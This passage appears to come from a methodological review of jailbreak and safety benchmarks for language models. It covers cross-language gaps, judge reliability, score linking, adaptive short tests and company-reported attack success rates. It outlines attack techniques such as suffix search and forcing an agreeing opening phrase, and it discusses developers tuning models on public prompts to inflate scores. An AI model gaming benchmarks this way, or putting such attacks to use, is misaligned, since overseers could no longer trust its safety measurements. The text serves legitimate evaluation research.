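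Zhang and colleagues describe θ as independent of language, but δ is zero in English, so θ is the model's safety in English. When they ranked configurations by θ instead of by raw success rate over all ten languages, 43 percent moved by at least ten places. Within any one language, the rankings by raw rate and by estimated safety were much more similar. Most of the movement therefore seems to arise because θ measures safety only in English, while the raw rate covers all ten languages.

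The responses alone cannot separate γ from τ. If γ rises by 1 for Swahili and τ falls by 1 for every Swahili prompt, all the predictions stay the same. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 of the 315 prompts as anchors and required τ to be very close to zero for them. For the other 275, they used a horseshoe prior, a starting assumption that most gaps are near zero but a few may be large. The finding that most gaps are small therefore partly results from these assumptions.

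### Which languages and prompts were less safe

Zhang and colleagues collected about 1.9 million responses from their 61 model configurations. Attack success rates were highest in English for 22 of the configurations, although earlier research had found that models are less safe in languages with little training data. The 22 were all 16 configurations from xAI's Grok family, all four from DeepSeek and two of Anthropic's five. Attacks on the Grok configurations succeeded 22.0 percent of the time in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. OpenAI's models often had their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

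A model might seem safe in Bengali only because it did not understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked Grok's responses for this, and correcting for it changed the rates by less than one percentage point. They also found that 22 of 53 configurations failed most in English on XSafety. These included eight OpenAI configurations that had not done so on the earlier prompts, but not eight Grok configurations that had. Whether a model fails most in English therefore depends on the prompts as well as on the model.

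*XL-SafetyBench*, by contrast, found a lower attack success rate in English than in four other languages. Averaged over ten frontier models, the rate was 34.5 percent in English and 43.6 to 48.3 percent in French, German, Japanese and Spanish. The benchmark adapts its prompts to particular countries, so its results cannot separate the effect of language from that of country. Neither study supports a general rule that a model's English rate is a lower or an upper limit for its rate in other languages.

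The gaps for individual prompts appear to be real. Estimates from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.90, and including τ raised the AUC for predicting randomly hidden responses from 0.887 to 0.939. Part of that gain may come from near-duplicates, because the analysis still included responses to the same prompt from other configurations of the same model.

Differences in translation quality explain only about 1 percent of the variation in the gaps, since the rank correlations between τ and automatic measures of translation quality are about −0.10, and 0.10 squared is 0.01. However, a rank correlation ignores how large the biggest gaps are, and bad translations do cause some of those. For example, one English prompt asks how to hot-wire a car, but its Bengali version asks how to warm one up. Its τ in Bengali is 8.2, among the largest in the study. The benchmark can count an answer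 to the Bengali question as a failure even though the answer doesn't help anyone steal a car.

Native speakers also examined 30 prompts that had perfect translations but extreme gaps. They thought 12 of these involved an idea foreign to the culture or sounded less threatening in that culture. One example mentions a US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries.

### Checks of the MultiJail judge

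A judge that is more accurate in some languages than in others could by itself produce gaps between languages. Two of the paper's authors therefore labelled 300 responses, 30 in each language, and compared their labels with those of the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Their labels matched the judge's on 93.2 and 96.6 percent of the responses. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.80 for one author and 0.83 for the other.

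This agreement is high, but it varied by language. Kappa averaged 0.96 in English, 0.80 in Thai and 0.73 in both Bengali and Chinese. Native speakers helped assess the Thai, Bengali and Chinese responses. Kappa was perfect in Arabic, Korean and Swahili, but the evaluators relied on machine translation for those languages and may have missed the same nuances as the judge. With only 30 responses per language, changing one label can move kappa noticeably.

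Other judges suggest that GPT-5.2 may be slightly lenient towards OpenAI's own models. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score responses from three configurations:

| Judge compared with GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.1% → 27.0% | 6.5% → 7.8% | 2.8% → 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.8% → 32.7% | 6.6% → 9.7% | 2.8% → 3.6% |

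With Gemini as judge, only GPT-4o mini's rate rose. With Claude as judge, all three rates rose, GPT-4o mini's by nearly half. The models' order did not change, and the shifts are small compared with the gap between Grok and the others, but they could matter when comparing GPT-4o mini with a model that has a similar rate.

Judges also disagreed more about prompts with large gaps. Their verdicts differed 17.7 percent of the time for the hundred largest values of τ, positive or negative, compared with 9.8 percent for the rest. The judging may therefore explain part of the gap for some of the most extreme prompts.

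### The same question in ability tests

Ability tests have definite answers, so disagreements between judges cannot explain DIF in them. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about a hundred open models translated versions of two tests, MGSM (school mathematics problems in 11 languages) and Global MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects in seven languages).

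After allowing for the overall difficulty of each language, they found significant DIF relative to English in 48.3 percent of the mathematics items and 31.8 percent of the MMLU items they tested. Among the items with DIF, the chance of a correct answer shifted by about 38 percentage points on average. If translation changes the relative difficulty of so many arithmetic problems, researchers cannot safely assume that requests about crime or hate speech will work alike in every language.

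The results also cast doubt on the MultiJail analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which gives each prompt the same discrimination in all ten languages. Dhar and colleagues measured how similarly items ranked across languages, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For the mathematics test, agreement was 0.54 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. If discrimination also varies by language for safety prompts, some of what Zhang and colleagues measure as τ may be a difference in discrimination, which makes the gap between languages vary with the level of safety.

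### Near-tied models and the choice of items

DIF matters to a ranking only if it changes the order of models. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested for such changes on five ability benchmarks, using open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families.

They split the models into two halves, keeping all models uploaded by one account together. In one half, they adjusted for differences in ability, using up to 128 dimensions, and estimated how much each item still favoured some families. They kept the half of the items with the least DIF, while preserving the original weight of each subject and difficulty level. They used these items to score the models in the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. As a control, they drew 1,000 random sets of items with the same size and make-up.

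The overall rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 between the full tests and the low-DIF versions. Close contests were much less stable. These are the percentages of pairs that changed order, among models from different families whose full scores were within one percentage point:

| Benchmark | Low-DIF items | Random items |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1 | 18.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1 | 25.2 |
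| MMLU | 40.7 | 16.3 |
| HellaSwag | 30.9 | 11.4 |
| WinoGrande | 33.8 | 34.7 |

On MMLU-Pro, the full test predicted the order of models on the low-DIF items little better than chance, although those items make up half of the test. The effect extended beyond near ties. When Zheng and Yang included all MMLU-Pro pairs within five points, 23.6 percent changed order on the low-DIF items, compared with 4.5 percent on random items.

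Differences between families do not explain all of this. In the first four benchmarks, near-tied models from the *same* family also changed order about ten points more often on the low-DIF items than on random ones, so choosing items this way must also change something else about the test. The size of the effect also depends on how the analyst adjusts for ability. With another method, the excess over random items fell from 24.4 to 9.2 points on MMLU and from 16.9 to 7.5 on BIG-Bench Hard, though both remained significant.

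No family gained consistently from the low-DIF items. Zheng and Yang do not claim that these items make a better test, because an item may favour one family by measuring something that family is really better at. Their result shows that a one-point lead often depends on which reasonable set of items the test uses.

WinoGrande is probably the closest of the five to a safety benchmark in size. It has 1,267 items, while each of the others has more than 5,000, and random selection of items alone reversed a third of its near ties. HarmBench has about 400 text items, so a one-point difference there amounts to about four responses. Chance differences in which requests are included can reverse a lead that small, even without DIF.

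### Few models, and related ones

DIF tests in education often have hundreds or thousands of test-takers in each group, but the HarmBench comparison had only 32 models in total. In the invented example above, 40 models were too few to establish an odds ratio of 3.6 even for a single item, and testing 398 items requires a much stricter cut-off to limit false alarms. Tests of this size can detect only very large DIF, so an unflagged item may still favour one developer considerably.

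Shared training causes the opposite problem. If every model in the invented example appeared twice, the odds ratio would stay at 3.6 but p would fall from 0.09 to 0.01, although the copies add no information. Related models can have the same effect to a lesser degree. The 11 Anthropic models in the HarmBench study include Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 twice each, with and without extended reasoning. The cut-off comes from simulated tables in which all models are independent once their trait is known. Stewart and colleagues therefore warn that similarities among a developer's models may have inflated the number of flags.

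One remedy is to remove near-duplicates. Land and Bikel chose their 114 models so that the correlation between any two models' patterns of right and wrong answers was below 0.8. With only 11 models from one developer, removing near-duplicates could leave too few to test. When Zhang and colleagues kept only one configuration per language model, six of the 16 still failed most in English. That supports the finding for these models, but it is weak evidence of how common the pattern is among developers, because four of the 16 are versions of Grok.

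### The circular choice of anchors

Anchors must work alike for all groups, but researchers have to test for DIF to find such items. Suppose that six of ten prompts become one unit harder in translation and the other four do not change. An analyst who uses the four as anchors will conclude that the language adds no difficulty and that the six have DIF. An analyst who uses the six as anchors will conclude that the language adds one unit of difficulty and that the four are unusually easy. Both conclusions fit the responses equally well.

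A common way to choose anchors is to test each item against all the others and keep those that differ least. *Anchor Point Selection* explains that this method assumes DIF in one direction cancels DIF in the other. When the two don't cancel, false alarms become much more frequent.

The language studies used related methods to choose anchors. Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. Zhang and colleagues removed prompts that almost all or almost no responses handled safely, then kept the 40 whose parameters differed least from English on average. They had also tried a standard method that repeatedly removes items with DIF from the anchor set, but it left no anchors because it found no prompts that worked alike in all ten languages.

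They then tested their method on simulated data in which they knew which prompts had DIF. When half of the prompts had DIF, and it made some harder and others easier in equal measure, 4 percent of the chosen anchors had DIF. When all the DIF made prompts harder, 60 percent did, which is worse than choosing at random. In a simulation based on the gaps estimated from MultiJail, the figure ranged from 2.5 to 27 percent, depending on how many prompts had DIF. Because those estimated gaps depend on the chosen anchors, Zhang and colleagues treat this simulation as a consistency check, not as independent proof.

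The choice of reference language also affects which gaps are largest. When each of the other nine languages replaced English in turn, the lists of the hundred largest gaps shared only about 55 entries on average, but the number of configurations that were least safe in English stayed between 19 and 22. That finding also appears in the raw success rates, which need no anchors, so it is more reliable than any list of the prompts that cause trouble in a particular language.

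Researchers could avoid this circularity by choosing anchor prompts based on their content before seeing any responses, for instance by asking native speakers which prompts have exact equivalents. But the 30 prompts that showed extreme gaps despite perfect translations would have passed this check.

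## Converting scores from one benchmark to the scale of another

Tests for DIF need models that have answered the same prompts, but a reader of published results often has one model's rate on one benchmark and another model's rate on a different one. To compare a model's 30 percent attack success rate on benchmark X with other models' rates on benchmark Y, the reader could convert it to Y's scale. Nobody seems to have published such a conversion for jailbreak benchmarks. Examination boards have established methods for converting scores between tests, and the conditions for using those methods show how much a conversion between jailbreak benchmarks would require.

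### Linear and equipercentile conversion

Suppose the same pool of models has taken both benchmarks. Their rates have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10 on X, and a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20 on Y. A rate of 30 on X is one standard deviation above the mean, so linear conversion matches it with the rate one standard deviation above the mean on Y, which is 70. In general,

y = μ_Y + (σ_Y/σ_X)(x − μ_X),

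where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Here that gives 50 + (20/10)(30 − 20) = 70.

The same formula turns 50 percent on X into 110 percent on Y, which is impossible. Equipercentile conversion avoids this by matching ranks within the pool of models. If 84 percent of the models have a rate of 30 percent or lower on X, then 30 percent on X converts to the rate on Y that 84 percent of them do not exceed. The result always lies within the range of real scores, and the method works even if the relation between the benchmarks is curved.

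Equipercentile conversion needs more data, because each part of the curve depends on the few models that score there. In a pool of 100 models, the safest 5 percent is only five models, often the ones readers most want to compare. If many models have a rate of zero on X, their ranks are tied and the method cannot distinguish them.

Either method will produce a conversion between any two columns of numbers. Moses (2025) repeats a warning in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* that one could align the scales of two sets of random numbers, but the result would predict nothing.

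### How the pool of models changes the conversion

Now take a second pool, from developers who trained their models against the kind of attack that Y uses. These models do as well as the first pool on X but better on Y:

| Pool | Mean and SD on X | Mean and SD on Y | 30 on X becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20, 10 | 50, 20 | 70 |
| Second | 20, 10 | 30, 10 | 40 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 20, 10 | 40, 18.7 | 59 |

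The same 30 percent becomes 70, 40 or 59 percent, depending on which models the analyst happened to test.

A difference in overall safety between pools doesn't necessarily change the conversion. Suppose every model's rate on Y is twice its rate on X plus 10 points. A less safe pool with a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 5 on X then has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10 on Y, so a rate of 30 on X still converts to 70 on Y. The conversion changes only when models with equal rates on X have different rates on Y in different pools.

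Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, use this to check whether two tests can be equated at all. They measure how far the conversions for separate groups lie from the conversion for everyone, relative to the spread of scores on Y. In the table, the two pools' conversions differ from the joint one by 11 and 19 points, which gives a root mean square of 15.5 points, or 0.83 standard deviations. Moses describes a traditional rule that a difference between conversions matters once it exceeds half a unit of the reported score, which would be half a point for rates in whole percentages.

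### What equating requires

Equating is the strict kind of linking, after which it makes no difference which test a score came from. Dorans and Holland's list has five requirements, and Moses adds equal conditions as a sixth:

- *Same construct.* Both tests measure the same attribute.
- *Equal conditions.* Instructions, scoring and administration are the same.
- *Equal reliability.* Both tests are equally precise, and both are precise enough.
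- *Symmetry.* Converting from X to Y and back returns the original score.
- *Equity.* At every level of the trait, a test-taker has no reason to prefer one test to the other.
- *Population invariance.* Every group of test-takers gives the same conversion.

Equity can fail when two benchmarks are not equally reliable, although *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a commentary on the five-part list, calls equal reliability more of a convenience than a requirement. Suppose a company will buy only models with a measured rate below 20 percent, and a developer has a model whose true rate is 30 percent on both X and Y. If X has 400 requests and Y has 50, the model has less than one chance in 100,000 of passing on X and about a 4 percent chance on Y. The developer would do better to choose Y, even though the two benchmarks measure the same thing and have the same average difficulty.

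Moses describes the requirements as aspirations that real tests never fully meet. But jailbreak benchmarks fall far short of them. AdvBench and HarmBench use different requests and judges, and published studies also differ in the attacks they use and the number of attempts they allow.

Equal conditions would not be enough either, because a shared judge can have different error rates for different models. HarmBench fixes the length of responses because success rates fall as responses get longer. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge's errors depend on length, since adding text to the end of a harmful answer can hardly make it harmless. Fixing the length treats every model alike but does not make the judge more accurate.

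### Weaker links and predictions

When two tests are similar but not equivalent, testing organisations can publish a concordance, a table that aligns their scores for a particular group of test-takers. The best-known example links the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance tests. A concordance uses the same formulas as equating, but the aligned scores are not interchangeable and the table may be wrong for subgroups.

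A reader who only wants the best guess about one model's rate on Y needs a prediction instead. Linear regression multiplies the slope by the correlation ρ (rho) between the benchmarks:

predicted y = μ_Y + ρ(σ_Y/σ_X)(x − μ_X).

With ρ = 0.6, the prediction for a model with 30 percent on X is 62 percent, not 70. Part of what raised its rate on X was specific to X, so its rate on Y is probably closer to the average. Regression also fails the symmetry requirement, because predicting X from 62 percent on Y gives 23.6 percent, not 30.

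The prediction is also very uncertain. Its errors have a standard deviation of σ_Y√(1 − ρ²), here 16 points, so the 95 percent range runs from about 31 to 93 percent. Converting an individual model's score with a concordance is just as uncertain, but a table of matched scores doesn't show this.

Moses reports a rule that a concordance is worth making only if the tests correlate at 0.866 or more, the level at which regression halves the uncertainty about the second score. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench meet this threshold, with trait estimates that correlate at 0.89. AdvBench and Health-ORSC, a benchmark of health questions with the same type of judge, correlate at 0.58 in the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, so regression reduces the uncertainty by only 19 percent. A rough concordance between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench is therefore feasible for plain requests scored by each benchmark's own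 judge. It would give no information about rates under an attack that neither data set includes.

### Linking through common requests or common models

If no model has taken both benchmarks, their scores can be linked only through requests that appear in both. Moses gives the usual advice that such a shared set, called an anchor, should have at least 20 items or make up 20 percent of the test, and should resemble the whole test in content and average difficulty. The 18 requests that JailbreakBench took from AdvBench are slightly too few for JailbreakBench and make up less than 4 percent of AdvBench. Even with the same attack, settings and judge, they could link the scores only if the researchers published a result for each request.

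Item response theory can use such an anchor to join two separate calibrations, each of which has its own zero and unit. The mean-sigma method finds a straight line that makes the anchor's difficulties agree in mean and standard deviation:

θ_Y = Aθ_X + B.

If the shared requests have difficulties with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on X's scale, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8 on Y's, then A = 0.8 and B = 0.5. A model with a trait of 1 on X's scale then has a trait of 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.3 on Y's. When the benchmarks share models instead of requests, the analyst calculates A and B from the models' trait estimates in the same way.

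After this step, a trait value gives an expected success rate on either benchmark. Suppose every request has a discrimination of 1, with a difficulty of −1 on X and 1 on Y. A rate of 30 percent on X then implies a trait value of about −0.15, which gives an expected rate of 76 percent on Y. The calculation assumes that one trait determines the responses to both benchmarks.

Language models suit the common-test-taker design better than people do. Pupils who sit two long exams get tired, and they may learn something from the first that helps with the second. A tester can send a model each prompt in a fresh conversation, so the order of the tests doesn't matter. Federiakin also notes that models' "infinite stamina" allows very long tests.

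*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calibrated five ability benchmarks on more than 3,000 models. Fitting thousands of items at once would have taken too much computation, so the researchers split the items into subsets of at least 100, fitted each subset separately and joined the results by the mean-sigma method. Every model had answered every item, so the whole pool of models served as the anchor.

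The subsets in that study came from the same item bank and used the same kind of scoring. The same arithmetic would work for AdvBench and HarmBench, but the common scale would mean little unless both benchmarks measured the same trait and used comparable judges.

### How many shared models a link needs

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited how well public data up to August 2026 can link AI benchmarks. All the links in the audit are between ability benchmarks. One connects two versions of a measure from the evaluation group METR, the length of the tasks a model completes half of the time. Seven models had results on both versions.

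Costa fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the old and new scores. A slope of 1 would mean that scores on the new version are the old scores multiplied by a constant factor. The estimated slope was 1.206, with a 95 percent interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so a model with twice the old score tended to have about 2.3 times the new one. Multiplying every old score by the same factor would therefore convert the scores poorly.

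A second link, between the knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, used six models scored on both tests. The slope was 0.976 when Costa expressed scores as log-odds but 1.312 when they were plain percentages. Attack success rates are also percentages, so anyone who links them has to choose a scale and justify it.

With six or seven shared models, Costa had an 80 percent chance of detecting that a slope differed from 1 only if the difference was about 25 percent or more. Detecting a 10 percent difference would take about 23 shared models for the MMLU link and about 31 for the METR link. These projections assume the same noise and spread of scores as in the existing data, so they are at best a rough guide for safety benchmarks.

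Doubling the standard deviation of the shared models' scores makes the slope as precise as quadrupling the number of shared models would. Linking two jailbreak benchmarks therefore requires some unsafe models as well as safe ones, and a benchmark on which nearly every model scores close to zero is hard to link.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 134 models with complete results on eight safety benchmarks, so a shortage of models is probably not the main obstacle. Checking invariance takes many more, however. Detecting a 10 percent difference between two developers' slopes would require roughly twice Costa's numbers, or about 46 to 62 models from each developer. Alibaba's Qwen family had only 36 models in that study.

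### What researchers have published instead

Work on jailbreak benchmarks has focused on the differences that a conversion would have to account for. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), for example, applies widely used judges to the same responses and compares their verdicts with human judgments. Such data could help convert one judge's scores to the other's, but the benchmarks would still use different requests and attacks.

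*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* divides each system's rate of unsafe responses by that of a reference system. Ratios of 0.5 or less are graded "Very Good" and ratios of 3 or more are graded "Poor". Using such a ratio to convert scores to another benchmark would link the two scales through a single shared model. If the reference system scores 10 percent on X and 40 percent on Y, a model with 30 percent on X has a ratio of 3, which would convert to an impossible 120 percent on Y.

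The term "score equating" does appear in research on ability benchmarks. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. About 90 percent of the possible pairs of configuration and benchmark had no score. For each benchmark, they fitted a curve that gives the expected score at each level of one shared ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used ranking of models, uses a similar method.

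Lin and Lin tested their rankings on benchmarks left out of the fitting. In the stricter of two comparisons, the average rank correlation was 0.804 with ten selected benchmarks and 0.839 with all eligible ones. The method is useful for prediction, but it does not equate scores in the strict sense, because the benchmarks measure different skills under different conditions. All the curves also rise with the same ability, so the basic model cannot represent two benchmarks that order the same models differently, as safety benchmarks often do. Spagliardi and colleagues consider it a mistake even to judge a short safety test by how well it predicts other safety benchmarks, since these target different harms.

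### Short and adaptive safety tests

Researchers have had more success at reproducing a benchmark's score from a few of its own items. In the two-parameter model, the information that an item gives about a model's trait is

I = a²P(1 − P),

where P is the probability of a safe response. With a = 2, an item gives 1 unit of information when P is 0.5 but only 0.19 when P is 0.95. An adaptive test estimates the trait after every response and picks the most informative remaining item, so different models get different prompts.

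Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated items on three quarters of their models and tested the method on the rest. About ten adaptively selected items estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18 to 34 percent less error than ten random items. The estimates had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full benchmark scores and required 97 to 99 percent less testing. With 50 items, random selection did as well as adaptive selection or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

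Spagliardi and colleagues got more mixed results. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 items, six adaptively chosen items gave a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full benchmark, compared with 0.73 for six random ones. On HarmBench, 17 random items did slightly better than 17 adaptively chosen ones (0.92 versus 0.90). On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, the adaptive method reached only 0.82 after 3,000 items, while random selection reached 0.90 after about 556. SafetyBench results were available for only 29 models, and ten of those were set aside for testing, so the item parameters may have been estimated too poorly to guide the selection.

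These high correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear, because each test set in that study had only ten models. If every model in a ranking of ten swapped places with a neighbour, the rank correlation would still be 0.94. Short tests are good for spotting large changes, such as those between versions of a model during training, but not for ranking models with similar scores.

A short test also does not translate one benchmark into another. Ten HarmBench items can reproduce a HarmBench score because they share its requests, its judge and that judge's mistakes, but they contain no information about how HarmBench relates to AdvBench. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that items from other benchmarks are poor substitutes. When they replaced a short truthfulness test with one of the same length drawn from all eight benchmarks, the rank correlation with TruthfulQA fell from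 0.73 to 0.60.

Short tests could still make linking cheaper. A laboratory that can't afford to run two full benchmarks on 60 models might be able to run 50 items from each, and could then check whether the conversion is the same for models from different developers.

### Anchors that change over time

Even a good link can go out of date. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* argues that developers can train models on public prompts and tune them against public judges, which improves scores without making the models more robust. The paper does not measure this effect, but a small calculation shows how much error it could cause in a link.

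Suppose one group of models takes X, an equally safe group takes Y, and both take the same anchor requests. Suppose also that the logistic model holds with a discrimination of 1, and that both groups have an attack success rate of 30 percent on every part of the test. Then the second group's developers train their models on the anchor requests, and the group's rate on them falls to 10 percent. The analyst concludes that the second group is safer by 1.35 units of the trait. Because that group's rate on the rest of Y is still 30 percent, the analyst also concludes that Y is harder than X by the same amount. The link then converts 30 percent on X to 62 percent on Y, when it should give 30 percent.

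Keeping the anchor requests private protects against this but makes the link harder for outsiders to check. MLCommons withholds its attack prompts, but for the v1.0 benchmark it builds them from 264 requests in a public practice set. It plans to switch to a private set.

Saturation weakens an anchor even when no model has been trained on it. With 20 anchor requests, a model whose true attack success rate is 1 percent will show no successful attacks 82 percent of the time, and a model whose true rate is 3 percent will show none 54 percent of the time. The anchor can therefore hardly distinguish the two models, though attacks succeed three times as often on one as on the other. Harder requests would distinguish them better, but those requests would also have to be linked to the old scale.

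Shared models can serve as anchors without either problem if they stay the same. Open-weight models are the safest choice because a laboratory can keep a copy, whereas a company may change or withdraw a model offered only online. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe a check for such changes that compares new responses with stored ones. Using 500 items, the check correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. But new models differ more and more from old ones, so a conversion based on old models may fail for the models that people want to compare.

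Every new link also adds error. If each link has an independent error of 3 points, a chain of four has an error of about 6. From 1994 to 2016, the SAT addressed this by linking each new version to four old ones. Moses says this helps expose a faulty link and makes the result depend less on any one link. Jailbreak benchmark maintainers could do the same by running several earlier versions on a fixed set of open models whenever they change the requests or the judge.

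## Rates in published benchmarks and company reports

Two rates can be compared or converted only if researchers counted the right responses for each, which depends first on the requests. For the comparison of 17 attacks described earlier, Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories in the usage policies of OpenAI, Google and other providers. Sent once, without any attack, these requests succeeded 31 to 52 percent of the time, depending on the model. In some categories, such as adult content, the rate reached 80 to 94 percent.

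Chouldechova and colleagues reread the requests to see whether the models were really that unsafe. They found many requests for information that the policies don't forbid, such as tips on using adult dating apps and an explanation of how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

### Requests that break no policy

They judged the ten requests about "political activities" one by one, using the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force during the original study. Answering one of the requests would clearly break the policy, and answering two others clearly would not. The other seven were borderline, often because they begin with "can you", which may only be a question about whether the model is able to do something. Llama 3 responded to one of these, a request for campaign materials aimed at various demographic groups, by saying that it could help and asking for details. It refused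 the one clear violation, a question about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages.

Suppose a model refuses the one clear violation and answers the other nine requests. Its attack success rate is 90 percent. If the two harmless requests are removed and the borderline ones count as violations, the rate is seven out of eight, or 88 percent. If only the clear violation counts, the rate is zero. Chu and colleagues reported rates above 80 percent for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses, but a model could score that high without answering any request that clearly violates the ban.

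Harmless requests in a benchmark can also cause models to be ranked in the wrong order. Suppose 30 percent of the requests are harmless. A model that refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one has a measured attack success rate of 30 percent. Another model answers 10 percent of the harmful requests and 20 percent of the harmless ones, so its rate is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 13 percent. The second model looks much safer, although it answers more harmful requests and refuses more harmless ones.

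Companies also disagree about what is harmful. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) point out that AdvBench includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places. They recommend restricting jailbreak datasets to content that most or all developers consider harmful. This would make comparisons fairer, but the datasets would miss harms that only some companies prohibit.

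### What safety benchmarks usually report

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166, or 79 percent, rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels with something like an industry standard or earlier research. Two models can therefore have the same attack success rate even if one produces mild insults and the other usable instructions for violence.

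A rate also treats every category of request as equally common. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests that a model does not refuse by the share of real queries that fall into the category. They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, using WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to estimate how common each category is. Their formula gives these results:

| Category | Not refused | Share of real queries | Expected per 100,000 queries |
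|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 |

The paper prints 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content. Neither number follows from the formula, and they reverse the order of the two categories. The error doesn't change the general point that categories with fairly similar refusal rates differ enormously in how often users would get an answer. But the calculation assumes that benchmark requests are as difficult and as harmful as real queries in the same category. Many real queries about sex or violence are probably harmless, so the last column is better read as a rough measure of exposure than as a count of harmful answers.

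### Noise at each stage of an evaluation

Even with the same requests and the same attack, small, reasonable technical choices can change a rate considerably. Beyer and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with an attack that searches for text to add to the request. The attack succeeded on 77 percent of requests with the chat template that Meta recommends and 85 percent with the default template from Hugging Face's software library. Storing the model's weights in a compressed 8-bit format lowered the rate from 77 to 71 percent, and removing the system message lowered it to 47 percent.

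Some technical choices also affect models unequally. Many attacks try to make the model begin its answer with a fixed phrase of agreement. A model that would naturally agree in different words is harder to attack this way, so it looks more robust than it is.

The judge can add another error that varies by model. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges, the HarmBench classifier and a small StrongREJECT model, on more than five million responses. They found biases of up to 25 percent for particular attacks and up to 24 percent across models, although the four models compared all derive from Mistral 7B. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new attack or defence check about 100 responses by hand.

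They also give arguments for current practices. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries per request, so larger datasets would slow research and exclude laboratories with little computing power. Small datasets can be enough when an effect is large, as in a study that used 50 requests to show that attacks adapted to each model can reach very high success rates. Judges will never be perfect because language is ambiguous, but researchers keep improving them. Other fields, such as image generation, have advanced quickly despite flawed metrics.

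This is a good defence of small experiments as a way to find promising methods, but a weaker defence of published rankings. With 50 requests per model and success rates near 50 percent, the 95 percent margin on the difference between two models is about 20 points. Such a test can distinguish 90 percent from 20 percent but not 55 from 45. Progress in a field also doesn't show that any particular small gap was real. Beyer and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise, in which each benchmark includes a small subset for development and researchers use the full set for their main claims.

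### Figures from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

Companies mostly compare a new model with their own earlier ones. A dash in the following table means that the detail is missing from the passage that reports the figure.

| Models | Result | Requests | Attempts | Judge | System prompt | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% and 59% refused | OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks | – | – | – | The model's own refusals |
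| Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.6 Flash | 3.7 is 1.17 points worse | Google's text safety test | – | Automated | – | – |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 | 0.41% and 2.09% successful attacks | Prompt injections in coding | 200 per scenario | – | – | – |

The first row comes from OpenAI, which attributes the improvement to new training techniques. If OpenAI tested both models in the same way, the figures support a ranking of the two models and an estimate of the difference between them on these requests. They do not establish how often attacks would succeed on other requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar warning about the company's alignment tests, where an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

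The failure rates also depend on how OpenAI collected the jailbreaks. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on a tenth of a large pool of requests, and their failures are unrelated. If a test used only the requests the older model failed on, the older model would fail 100 percent of them and the newer one 10 percent. OpenAI's safety overview also reports that Astra responds more safely than Sol to challenging requests from real use and human red teaming. Readers can't interpret that result without knowing whether OpenAI chose the requests because an earlier model had handled them badly.

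The second row, from Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, gives the change in the rate of unsafe responses but not the rate itself. An increase of 1.17 percentage points could mean that the rate doubled from about 1.2 percent or that it barely changed from 40 percent. If the rate was near 5 percent and the two sets of responses were independent, Google would have needed about 2,700 requests per model for a difference of this size to be statistically significant. Google describes the two models as similar, which is reasonable for a single increase of this size, but five such increases would add up to almost six points.

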